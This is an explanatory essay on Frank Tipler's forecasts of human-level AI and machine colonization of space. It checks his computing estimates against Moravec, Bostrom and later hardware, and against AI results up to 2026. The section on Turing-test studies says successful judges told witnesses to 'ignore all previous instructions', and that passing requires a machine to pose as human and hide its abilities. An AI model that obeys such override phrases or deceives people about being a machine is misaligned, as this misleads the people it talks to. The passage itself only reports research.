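# Frank Tipler's forecasts of human-level AI and machine colonization of space

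## What Tipler predicted and why his theory needed intelligent machines

In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, argued that physics implies that God exists and will one day raise the dead. He also forecast the year by which a supercomputer would work as fast as a human brain, the year by which a machine would hold a conversation that nobody could tell from a person's, and roughly when the first intelligent spacecraft would leave for another star.

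Tipler earned his PhD in 1976 in global general relativity, the field that Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking created to study space and time as a whole. According to the biographical note in his *From 2100 to the End of Time*, he also worked under John Wheeler, the physicist who named the black hole. He wrote *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) with the British astrophysicist John Barrow. By his own account, he began his career as a convinced atheist. He became interested in thinking machines because his theory of the universe's last moments does not work without them.

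### Why life has to fill the universe

Tipler starts from the Eternal Life Postulate, the assumption that the universe can sustain life until the end of time. He defends it mainly by appealing to its beauty. He thinks that every rival account of the future ends with the extinction of everything anyone could care about, and that physicists do well to prefer beautiful postulates to ugly ones.

The postulate requires a universe that stops expanding and collapses to a single point, a final state Tipler calls the Omega Point. By then life controls all matter and processes information without limit. The collapse takes a finite time, but the beings inside think faster and faster, so they could have infinitely many thoughts before it ends. The philosopher John Leslie, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 1995, called this the key to Tipler's version of immortality. Computers of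 that era would be powerful enough to perfectly simulate everyone who has ever lived, which is what Tipler means by resurrection.

All this takes energy, and by then the last stars will have burned out long ago. Life on Earth runs on a temperature difference. Plants take in energy from the hot Sun, and the planet sheds waste heat into cold space. A collapsing universe can supply a similar difference if it shrinks in two directions and keeps its size in the third, because radiation heats up along the directions that shrink. A universe left alone will almost never do this for long enough to be useful, so life has to steer the collapse.

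Tipler thinks steering is feasible because large systems under gravity are usually chaotic, meaning that the effect of a tiny push grows exponentially. In his example, a butterfly's one-metre flight between flowers puts the Earth on the opposite side of the Sun 500 million years later. But another butterfly may move the other way and cancel the effect, so pushes give control only if they are coordinated throughout the universe. Life must therefore have spread everywhere by about the time the collapse begins, which could be as much as five million trillion years from now.

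### Why machines have to make the journey

Life cannot stay on Earth forever in any case. The Sun's outer atmosphere will engulf the planet in about 7 billion years, but the biosphere will end long before that. As the Sun brightens, either the surface will become too hot for life or carbon dioxide will fall too low for photosynthesis. Tipler expects one of these to kill everything on Earth between 900 million and 1.5 billion years from now.

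Tipler thought the rockets of his day were already good enough to reach other stars, at least for the very patient, and that the missing technology was computers. He reasoned that because the stars are light-years apart, spare parts or new instructions from Earth would take years to arrive even at the speed of light, so a starship would have to repair itself and deal with surprises on the spot. That would require either a human crew or a computer with human-level intelligence. A self-sufficient ship with a crew would be enormously heavy, whereas a computer could be light and could carry the DNA sequences of humans and other species as data, then build living cells from them on arrival.

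This argument against crews is about cost, so someone with an unlimited budget could ignore it, and Tipler allowed that a crewed programme would be one special case of his scheme. Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, went much further and argued that no multicellular, carbon-based animal, including humans, is adapted to life away from Earth, and that the settlers of space will have to be something else.

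Tipler uses "human-level AI" to mean a machine that can do what a human mind can do. His criterion is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Tipler's version, a person types questions to two closed rooms, one holding a human and the other a computer, and tries to work out from the replies which room holds the computer. If the questioner still cannot tell "after days and weeks and years", the machine passes, and Tipler counts it as a person. He assumes that humans can eventually build such a machine, and calls this assumption the Strong AI Postulate.

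To settle a galaxy, machines must be able to build things where they arrive, as well as be intelligent. A universal constructor is a machine that can make any device, including itself, if it has the materials and the instructions. The mathematician John von Neumann had outlined how to build one. Tipler uses the term "von Neumann probe" for a spacecraft that carries a universal constructor with human-level intelligence. The probe flies to a star, makes copies of itself from asteroids and other debris, and sends the copies to other stars, where they do the same.

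People can also travel this way as what Tipler's later writings call human downloads, meaning human minds that run as programs on a computer. In 2015 he described AIs and human downloads as "basically the same organism". In the scenario on his website, both are exploring interstellar space by 2100, in ships that weigh no more than a kilogram.

### The forecasts of 1994

Tipler measured computer speed in the standard unit, floating point operations per second, or flops. Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers in scientific notation. A desktop computer of the early 1990s ran at a few million flops. A teraflops is a trillion flops, and Tipler settled on 10 teraflops as the speed of the human brain, based partly on the number of neurons and how often they fire.

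| Forecast | Date | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain's processing speed | about 2000 | The 10-teraflops estimate and the growth of computer speed |
| The fastest supercomputers reach 1,000 teraflops | 2002 | What Tipler took to be the consensus of experts |
| A personal computer at an ordinary price matches the brain | 2030 | A lag of about thirty years between the fastest machines and desktop ones |
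| A machine passes the Turing test | 2030 | Brain-equivalent hardware, and the assumption that a program can think |
| A von Neumann probe leaves for another star | about 2050 | A machine that can pass the Turing test, and construction at the scale of molecules |
| Probes have settled the whole galaxy | about 600,000 years after the first launch | An advance of one light-year every six years, including stops to make copies |

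An error near the top of the table affects the entries below it. If the brain does more than 10 teraflops' worth of work, hardware that can match it will arrive later. If such hardware is not enough to make a machine think, the probe will have no intelligent machine to control it, and colonization of the galaxy will be delayed.

### How far the dates depend on the cosmology

Tipler got these years by extending trends, above all the growth in computer speed that the roboticist Hans Moravec had charted, and not from the Omega Point theory. Anyone can extend the same trends without accepting Tipler's claims about the end of the universe, so a forecast that comes true does not support the theory. Tipler looked for support in physics predictions, such as the masses of two particles, the top quark and the Higgs boson. He also wrote that he did not yet believe in the Omega Point, because no experiment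 had confirmed it. In *Tipler*, a critical notice on the website Internet Infidels, the philosopher Graham Oppy doubts that even the particle masses would help much, since a universe with no Omega Point could have the same ones.

A missed date does not undermine the theory either, because the theory allows so much time. On Tipler's figures, the Earth has at least 900 million habitable years left, and a fast enough ship that leaves at any time in the next few billion years would still reach the far side of the universe just after the collapse begins. A machine that passed the Turing test in 2130 instead of 2030 would still be early enough. The German theologian and philosopher Mutschler (1995), in *Frank Tipler's Physical Eschatology*, made this a criticism, asking why anyone should hurry into space when humanity could wait seven thousand years and attend to more important matters first. Tipler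 later relaxed the schedule himself without changing the Omega Point theory to fit. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) expected human-level programs only "within a century or so".

In note 57 to Chapter II, Tipler writes that the Eternal Life Postulate guarantees that life of some sort will engulf the universe, but "It need not be us and our descendants." If humanity destroys itself, he says, another intelligent species will spread through the universe instead, and its descendants will resurrect us. He also argues in the note that we are most likely the only intelligent species in the visible universe, so this other species would probably live very far away.

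Tipler did not always allow for early human extinction. In an interview that Prisco (2002) published, he said humanity was now so close to colonizing space that the laws of physics would not let it die out before it had produced successors, whether human downloads or AIs. Human extinction before that point would refute this version of the theory. Human-level AI arriving later than he predicted still would not, because the claim sets no date.

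The theory does need machine intelligence to be possible at some time, and for more than flying the ships. As Leslie explains in the London Review of Books, the heat of the final collapse would vaporize flesh and silicon chips alike, so life can last to the end only if minds can move into some other material. Mutschler warned that if strong AI is false, humanity will have sacrificed a still-possible future on Earth to an impossible hope in space. A proof that no machine can ever think would therefore damage Tipler's theory much more than the absence of human-level AI in 2030.

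Tipler's cosmology requires the universe to collapse eventually, but in 1998 astronomers discovered that its expansion is speeding up. Tipler concedes that his theory would be false if the acceleration continued for ever. He argues that our descendants will stop it by converting enough matter into energy, which will allow the collapse to begin.

### How reviewers received the book

Birtel wrote in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, that responses to the book ran "from outrage to incredulity". The cosmologist George Ellis, whom Tipler had thanked in the acknowledgements, called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in *Nature*. Oppy quotes this verdict in *Colonising the Galaxies*. Leslie found the book fascinating and repeated its 2030 date for machine intelligence without objection.

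The forecasts about machines drew milder criticism than the theology. Writing for Internet Infidels, Oppy rejected nearly every other part of the theory, but he thought the dates for the Turing test perhaps "a little over-optimistic" and saw no objection in principle to intelligent machines. Mutschler was more skeptical. He considered critics of strong AI a clear majority in 1995, and attributed this to people repeatedly having to lower their expectations of what computers could do.

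## When computers would match the brain: Tipler's estimate and Moravec's

Tipler compared the brain with computers by how much information each can store and how fast each can process it. He was not very worried about storage. He assumed the brain has about 10 billion (10^10) neurons, which would hold 10^10 bits if each stored one bit. But most neurophysiologists think that memories are stored in the synapses, the connections between neurons. Tipler assumed there are at most 10^15 synapses, which at one bit each gives 10^15 bits, or about 125 terabytes.

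Tipler's colleague Dieter Flamm, a physicist in Vienna, put these numbers to a neurobiologist. The neurobiologist complained that physicists are "always trying to quantify the unquantifiable", then offered his own higher range, up to 10^17 bits. Tipler kept his figure of 10^15 bits and wrote that machines with that much storage already existed, so the obstacle was speed.

Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's storage was almost the same as Tipler's, but he used different assumptions. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he assumed a tenth as many synapses but gave each one byte (eight bits), for a total of 8 × 10^14 bits.

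### Counting neurons and synapses

To estimate the brain's speed, Tipler assumed that between 1% and 10% of neurons are firing at any moment, about 100 times a second. If each firing counts as one flop, 1% of 10^10 neurons firing 100 times a second makes 10^10 flops, or 10 gigaflops. He then supposed that every synapse does one flop each time its neuron fires, which he said gives 10 teraflops.

Tipler's figure of 10 teraflops doesn't follow from his own inputs. If 1% of the brain's 10^15 synapses are active 100 times a second, the brain runs at 10^15 flops, or 1,000 teraflops. If 10% are active, it runs at 10,000 teraflops. To get 10 teraflops with 1% of neurons firing, each neuron would need about 1,000 synapses, for a total of 10^13, which is a hundredth of the number he used to estimate memory one page earlier.

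Tipler's high estimate came from the computer scientist Jacob Schwartz, who thought that simulating one neuron would take at most 10 million flops. Multiplying by 10^10 neurons gives 100,000 teraflops, which Schwartz considered probably too high. With the 100 billion neurons that Moravec assumed, the figure would be ten times as high.

Tipler had estimates ranging from 0.01 to 100,000 teraflops, and he chose 10 teraflops as the best available. His synapse count doesn't support that figure, so it depends on Moravec's estimate, which Moravec reached without counting synapses.

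### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose it because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries signals about edges and movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs need roughly 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so doing this for a million patches ten times a second takes about a billion instructions per second.

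Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the hard part. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a short history of his own forecasts, Moravec (2004) recalled that for his book *Mind Children* (1988) he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations per second, the figure Tipler used. That recollection seems to be missing a step. Moravec's later work puts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which would give only one trillion.

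In the late 1990s Moravec scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He took the brain to be 100,000 times the size of the retina, which raised his estimate to 100 trillion operations per second. But he described the retina as half a millimetre thick and less than a centimetre square, and those dimensions imply only that the ratio is at least about 30,000. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called scaling from the retina to the brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

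Moravec offered one check on his estimate of the brain's computing power, the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue worked at the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

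Moravec and Schwartz were also estimating different things. Moravec's 100 trillion instructions per second is 1,000 for each neuron, which he admitted is probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, while Schwartz estimated the computing power needed to simulate each neuron separately. Their figures per neuron differ by a factor of 10,000, and that difference depends on how much of the brain's activity a program can leave out and still do the same job.

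In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, to get roughly 10^17 operations per second. He considered this close to an upper limit, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to rise above the noise. He also suspected that the retina is more efficient than the rest of the brain, since evolution has had more chance to perfect a simple task like finding edges. If so, scaling up from the retina gives too high a figure for the brain.

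Moravec counted instructions and Tipler counted flops, but the choice of unit makes little difference. Grace (2015) used a conversion based on real computers to turn Moravec's 100 trillion instructions per second into about 30 teraflops. By the same formula, the 10 trillion instructions per second that Tipler borrowed is about 4 teraflops.

### How the two men's dates compare

Moravec had been making this kind of forecast since the early 1970s. He first estimated, from the number of switching operations in the brain, that matching the brain would take a trillion operations per second. The computers in AI laboratories performed a million, and Moravec remembered that people thought his figure "horribly pessimistic". His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. Moravec thought a project on the scale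 of the Apollo programme could link a million microprocessors and reach a trillion operations per second in about ten years.

By the end of the 1970s, Moravec was predicting a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years, if AI received the kind of effort that went into the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected AI researchers to get a supercomputer, so he asked when they could afford enough computing power. In *Mind Children*, he predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. He later raised the target to 100 trillion operations per second and lowered the price to $1,000, but still arrived at about 2030 because computing costs had fallen faster than he expected during the 1990s.

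Moravec's doubts about supercomputers came from experience. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) described how AI researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Computing power per dollar rose sharply, but the money available for each machine fell just as quickly, so a typical AI program had no more power in 1990 than in 1960. He also saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when there were millions of inexpensive real people. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense at about $1,000. Grace found this puzzling, since a machine that could replace a worker on $50 an hour would be worth about $1 million.

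Tipler took three figures from Moravec: an estimate of 10 teraflops for the brain's computing power, a growth rate of 1,000 times every 20 years, and a thirty-year lag between the fastest computers and desktop ones. Using the lag, he got a date close to Moravec's for when personal computers would match the brain. But his date for supercomputers is earlier than Moravec's growth rate allows.

The calculation starts with the CM-5, a 100-gigaflops computer that the company Thinking Machines shipped to Los Alamos in January 1992. Tipler observed that the fastest computers had become a hundred times faster in the previous seven years. Another hundredfold gain at that rate would bring them to 10 teraflops in 1999. At Moravec's rate, the same gain would take about 13 years, until 2005. Tipler quoted Moravec's rate but concluded that the machines would arrive "by the end of the decade", which follows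 only from the faster rate.

His starting point was also generous, because 100 gigaflops was the CM-5's peak speed. The computer engineer Gordon Bell defined peak speed as the performance a manufacturer guarantees no program will exceed. Bell's *Ultracomputers* (1992) named a Japanese machine from NEC as the fastest computer of 1992, at about 20 gigaflops on a standard set of equations. Starting from 20 gigaflops delays Tipler's 1999 date to 2001 and the 2005 date to 2010.

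### Two mistakes about larger machines

Tipler thought the experts' consensus that computers would reach 1,000 teraflops by 2002 was consistent with the recent hundredfold gain in seven years. But going from 100 gigaflops to 1,000 teraflops is a ten-thousandfold gain, which would take until 2006 at his rate and until 2018 at Moravec's. The 2002 date works only if the starting point is the 2-teraflops machine that Danny Hillis, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had offered to build for $200 million, and which nobody had bought. From there, Tipler's rate reaches 1,000 teraflops in 2001.

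For the consensus, Tipler cited Henry Burkhardt and two 1992 articles by Bell, almost certainly the two titled *Ultracomputers*. The shorter one, published in *Science*, was about reaching a single teraflops by 1995. In the longer one, Bell wrote that 1,000-teraflops machines did not look feasible by 2001, even at half a billion dollars each, so he did not share the consensus Tipler claimed.

The other mistake is in Tipler's safety margin. He wrote that if a machine needed 10^17 bits and 100,000 teraflops to pass the Turing test, his estimates would be too low by "a mere factor of 100", which would add only seven years. A factor of 100 is correct for memory, since 10^17 is 100 times 10^15. For speed, going from 10 to 100,000 teraflops is a factor of 10,000. That adds 14 years at Tipler's rate and about 27 at Moravec's. For personal computers, 27 extra years would move his date from 2030 to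 2057.

### What the computers did

Supercomputer speeds grew nearly as fast as Tipler expected. *Onward to Petaflops Computing* (Bailey 1997) reports that a sustained speed of one teraflops was reached on 16 December 1996. Tipler had forecast a 10-teraflops supercomputer by about 2000. IBM's ASCI White had a peak speed of about 12 teraflops that year, but measured speeds did not pass 10 teraflops until 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator ran at 36 teraflops on the standard benchmark. Such power soon became much cheaper. In 2004, Moravec reported that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second.

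IBM's Roadrunner became the first computer to reach 1,000 teraflops in 2008, six years later than forecast. El Capitan, which became the fastest supercomputer in late 2024, runs at more than 1.7 million teraflops.

The table compares benchmark speeds with the two growth rates, both starting from the CM-5 in 1992. It also lists who thought each speed would match a brain. Grace collected the figures from the inventor Ray Kurzweil and from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008).

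| Speed in teraflops | Whose estimate of the brain | Date at Tipler's rate | Date at Moravec's rate | Supercomputer reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Tipler; Moravec in 1988 | 1999 | 2005 | 2002 |
| 100 | Moravec in 1998 | 2002 | 2012 | 2005 |
| 1,000 | Tipler's synapse count, done correctly with 1% active | 2006 | 2018 | 2008 |
| 10,000 | Kurzweil | 2009 | 2025 | 2011 |
| 100,000 | Schwartz; Bostrom's ceiling | 2013 | 2032 | 2018 |
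| 1,000,000 | Sandberg and Bostrom, for a simple simulation of every neuron | 2016 | 2038 | 2022 |

Supercomputer speeds stayed well ahead of Moravec's forty-year average but gradually fell behind Tipler's rate. Bostrom did better than either by giving ranges. In 1998 he expected supercomputers to reach 100 teraflops between 2004 and 2008 and 100,000 teraflops between 2015 and 2024, and they reached both speeds within those ranges.

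Tipler and Moravec were both too cautious about personal computers. AMD's Radeon R9 295X2, a gaming graphics card with two chips, reached about 11 teraflops in 2014 and cost $1,500. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti matched it with one chip in 2017, for $700. Tipler had expected personal computers to reach this speed in 2030, so his forecast was at least 13 years too late. They lagged behind supercomputers by about 15 years, half the lag he took from Moravec.

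The faster growth that Moravec charted in the 1990s explains most of the difference. Desktop computers in Tipler's day ran at a few megaflops and needed to become roughly 3 million times faster to match the brain. If their speed grew 1,000-fold every 20 years, they would reach that level in about 2036. By 1998, Moravec had found that computing power for a given price was doubling every year, or growing about 1,000-fold per decade. At that rate, they would reach it in about 2015.

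Graphics cards' speeds are not directly comparable with supercomputers', because the cards' are for 32-bit numbers and the supercomputers' are for 64-bit numbers. Bell reprinted a list of twelve ways to mislead people about computer performance, and the first was passing off 32-bit results as 64-bit ones. At 64 bits the GTX 1080 Ti runs at only about a third of a teraflops. That would matter for simulating the weather, but it matters less for matching a brain if Bostrom was right that a signal between neurons carries about 5 bits.

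Moravec's larger target was also reached early. Nvidia's RTX 5090 passed 100 teraflops at 32 bits in 2025, for $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. Moravec himself had become less confident by 2009. Grace noted that he thought costs had been falling more slowly since 1990, and that he allowed another 20 or 30 years.

### If the brain is faster than Tipler thought

Later estimates have mostly been higher than 10 teraflops. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought 1,000 teraflops would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than a billion teraflops at less than 10%. If 1,000 teraflops is right, the fastest supercomputer matched the brain in 2008, eight years after Tipler's date.

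The estimates are much higher for copying a brain in fine detail. Grace reports Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates that simulating the electrical behaviour inside each neuron would take 10 billion teraflops, and that including the cell's chemistry would take 10 trillion teraflops. No supercomputer comes near either speed on the standard benchmark. Grace calculated that an hour of brain-equivalent computing would have cost between $3 and $1 trillion in 2015, depending on the estimate used.

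## From a fast enough computer to a machine that thinks

In 1994 Tipler worked out when computers would be as fast as a brain, argued at length that a computer can think, and concluded that people should be able to build a machine as intelligent as themselves in "about thirty-odd years". That was his estimate of how long personal computers would take to reach 10 teraflops. He gave no separate date for the software and assumed that it would be ready by the time the machine was affordable.

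Tipler imagined a program that starts out knowing very little and learns by dealing with people and the world, as his daughters had, rather than one written entirely by hand. The girls were four and seven in 1993, and he had watched them use new words wrongly, hear other people use them, and gradually get them right. He wrote that neither could have passed the Turing test before the age of one, but that both could pass it easily by then.

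If a machine can learn like that, programmers only have to find the method of learning. Today's language models learn from examples, though mostly from enormous collections of text and not from conversation with a parent. Tipler did not describe a method, or estimate how long it would take to find one or how much computing the learning would need.

### His replies to Penrose and Searle

Roger Penrose, one of the founders of Tipler's field, thought that no program could match a human mind. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that people can see that such a statement is true while a computer following the rules cannot prove it, so human insight must go beyond computation.

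Tipler's main reply relied on the Bekenstein bound, a limit from quantum physics on how many different states an object of a given size and energy can be in. If the bound holds, a human being has a finite number of states and is therefore a finite state machine. A finite table could then list how the person responds to every input in every state, and a large enough computer could store that table.

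This reply doesn't show that the computer could be a practical size. In his web essay *From 2100 to the End of Time*, Tipler put the storage needed for a perfect simulation of one person at 10^45 bytes, about 10^31 times what he allowed for a machine that passes the Turing test. When he and Penrose argued over lunch in Berkeley in 1992, Penrose accepted the bound but suggested that something beyond known physics governs the jumps between states. Tipler answered that any such influence would count as an input. But a computer that didn't receive the same input might not behave like the person.

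The philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room full of books containing a program for conversing in Chinese. By following the instructions, he convinces the Chinese speakers outside that he understands the language, but he doesn't. Tipler replied that nobody could do this, because the program would fill more than 100 million books. He estimated that a brain needs 100 seconds to find a memory, and taking all the books off the shelf in that time would use the output of 300 million large nuclear power plants.

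That shows only that Searle would be too slow, which doesn't answer his question of whether following rules amounts to understanding. Tipler argued more convincingly that symbols get their meaning from what they are connected to. For example, a string of digits means "open valve 46" if it makes an oil refinery's computer open valve 46. This is why he wanted his program to learn among people.

Only Penrose's argument threatens the forecast. Searle starts by supposing that a machine passes the Turing test, and passing is all that Tipler predicted.

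### The dates he gave later

Tipler dated human-level AI at least eight times. He first did so before the book, in *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (Tipler, 1989), where he answered a theologian's questions about the end of the world. His undated web essay places Stephen Hawking's 1974 discovery about black holes twenty-five years in the past, so he probably wrote it in about 1999. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2007), a series of book reviews, includes the forecast from his book *The Physics of Christianity*, and The Speculist, a blog, includes one from his article for Pajamas Media. In *But We Shall All Be Changed* (Tipler, 2009), he replied to the website Edge's question about what would change everything. He was 62 and expected to see human-level AI before he died.

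| Year | Where | When he expected human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | *The Omega Point as Eschaton* | Probably within a century, certainly within a thousand years |
| 1994 | *The Physics of Immortality* | 2030 |
| About 1999 | *From 2100 to the End of Time* | By 2100 |
| 2007 | *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* | Within a century or so |
| 2007 | *The Physics of Christianity*, quoted by Fourmilab | By 2050 at the latest |
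| 2009 | *But We Shall All Be Changed* | Within two to three decades, so by 2029 to 2039 |
| Undated | Pajamas Media article, quoted by The Speculist | By 2030 |
| 2015 | *AI's Will Save Us All* | In about twenty years, so about 2035 |

Tipler's dates do not move steadily earlier or later, and the two from 2007 are more than fifty years apart. They seem to depend on the audience. The least precise are in academic papers whose arguments required only that intelligent machines be built eventually. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, for example, argues that aliens would have sent probes here long ago if they existed, and an error of a century would not affect that argument. Tipler credited the estimate in that paper to "most computer experts". He mostly gave general readers a date that many of them could live to see. The web essay is an exception, but it opens with a scene set in 2100 and requires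 the machines only by then.

Several of these dates are also outer limits. A machine that arrived in 2030 would satisfy both "by 2100" and "2050 at the latest", so Tipler may have had 2030 in mind all along. The clearest delay, in 2015, is only about five years.

Tipler's explanation for why human-level AI had not arrived changed more than his predicted date did. In 1994 he thought the obstacle was the cost of hardware. By 2009 he thought that 10 teraflops was more than enough for a minimal AI program, but that "we are missing some crucial idea". His example was the Game of Life, in which simple rules fill or empty the squares of a grid. It can in principle run any program, including an intelligent one, but in practice its patterns stop becoming more complex after a point, and he didn't know why. He thought the missing idea was the key to human creativity. His fallback was to copy an entire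 human personality into a program, together with a simulated environment, which he said would take a quantum computer.

In 2015 Tipler wrote that supercomputers already matched the brain but that nobody knew how to program human-level intelligence into them. He expected hackers to solve the problem once desktop machines were as powerful as those supercomputers. But by his 1994 figure, a gaming graphics card had been powerful enough since 2014, so he had in effect added twenty years for software.

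### Whether hardware can date AI

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the method altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, through an imaginary conversation with Moravec in 1988. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs given that knowledge. Only the first follows a steady trend, and not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

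On this view, the brain's speed is the wrong target. Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can do a billion sequential steps in that time, and a fast serial machine can imitate slow parallel parts much more easily than the reverse. A less skilled designer might need far more operations than a brain uses. Yudkowsky grants that Moravec almost got the year of the 10-teraflops supercomputer right, though he dates it to 2008, six years too late. Human-level AI did not arrive with that hardware.

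Moravec had evidence that hardware matters, most of it from robotics. He observed that AI programs had improved at about the pace at which researchers got faster computers. A million instructions per second was enough for a machine to follow a white line, and a hundred million was enough to follow a road. Programs that read printed text also improved with computer speed. At 10 million instructions per second they relied on detectors that people had designed for parts of letters, and past 100 million they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. If faster machines can learn what programmers used to work out, then knowledge depends partly on hardware, and Yudkowsky's factors are less separate than he makes them.

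In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a more careful forecast of this kind. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, using several guesses based on biology, and when companies could afford it. Her central date was in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, compares her forecast with what happened. Cotra had expected effective computing power, which counts both more hardware and better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her biggest error was in algorithms, whose efficiency tripled every year when she had expected a gain of about 30%. With measured growth rates, a later version of her model gives 2030, the same year as Tipler's forecast.

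This partly supports both sides. Progress has been smooth enough to measure, as Cotra assumed, and Alexander sees no sign so far of the revolution in methods that he took Yudkowsky to be predicting. But the forecast was off by about twenty years because of one poor estimate of how fast people would learn to build AI, which is the kind of ignorance Yudkowsky had warned about. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms even more weight. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that they have dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years, though he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

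### Running a mind and training one

Ten teraflops, Tipler's figure for the brain, is also a sensible figure for running an AI. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter (an adjustable number used for that token). A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore does about 200 billion operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads, it does about 10 trillion operations a second, or 10 teraflops. This model size is only an example, but it shows that a 10-teraflop machine could run a large modern model.

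A 10-teraflops machine could not have trained the model. If the training took 10^26 operations, the machine would need 10^13 seconds, or about 300,000 years, and finishing in three months would take more than a million such machines. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. With a tenth as many operations, one machine would still need about 30,000 years.

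Tipler's forecast leaves out the computing needed for training, although his example of his daughters shows roughly what he might have guessed. A brain that runs at 10 teraflops does about 10^21 operations in its first four years. Training with 10^26 operations uses about 80,000 times as many. If the brain runs at 1,000 teraflops, as Carlsmith thought likely, the ratio falls to about 800. Either way, Tipler was right to expect programs that learn, but they need much more computing than a child does. A researcher with one brain-speed computer could not have trained them.

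Moravec came closer in 1998, when he expected big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the learning and then copy the results into huge numbers of robots. Copying makes the expense bearable because a company can train a model once and run it for millions of people. But his ratio was too low, since it is more than a million in the example above.

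Including training would not necessarily have pushed Tipler's date back. A supercomputer would need a speed of about 3 million teraflops to do 10^26 operations in a year. Starting from the CM-5 in 1992, supercomputers would reach that speed in about 2018 at Tipler's growth rate and in about 2042 at Moravec's. But in 1994 nobody knew to aim for 10^26 operations.

### Machines that pass for people

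Machines have already passed short Turing tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had judges exchange typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. They tested several systems over 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each. In 254 games the machine was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, and judges chose it over the human 73% of the time. The judges weren't guessing at random, because they chose ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time.

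The character was an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without this character, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. Judges also made the test easier by making small talk in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The judges who did best said something bizarre or tried tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions.

A Finnish experiment in May 2026 allowed much more time. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish than models had done in English, because it would have seen less Finnish. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, and the model wrote its own instructions for playing a human. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on slang and grammar were wrong more often than right, while those who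 looked for known weaknesses of language models did somewhat better. The experiment was too small to rule out that judges would be right two times in three over many more games. It was also less thorough than the length of the games suggests, because the judges were answering other people's questions too and on average asked only about five of their own.

Machines did worse in two other settings. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group chats told AI agents from humans with 72% accuracy. The agents' messages were more than three times as long as people's, and at least one agent ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters, so better models with better instructions might have done well. *Human or Machine?* (2026) used a spoken test. In English, listeners judged the best system to be human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers. Tipler's test uses typed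 messages, so a machine could fail the spoken test and still pass his.

Tipler wanted the typing to go on for "days and weeks and years", but none of these experiments lasted even two hours. A judge with years to spare could learn which tricks expose a machine and check whether it remembers what it said months earlier. The machine would also have to hide anything it does better than a person would. Jones and Bergen found that judges were especially accurate when they identified a witness as human because the witness didn't know something any AI should know. Machines passed short tests five years before Tipler's date, but those results don't settle whether a machine could pass his longer version.

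### AI at the end of 2026

An AI that passed as human for years would have to hide many abilities that humans lack. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In October the company released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In 2009 Tipler had thought that creativity was what AI programs lacked.

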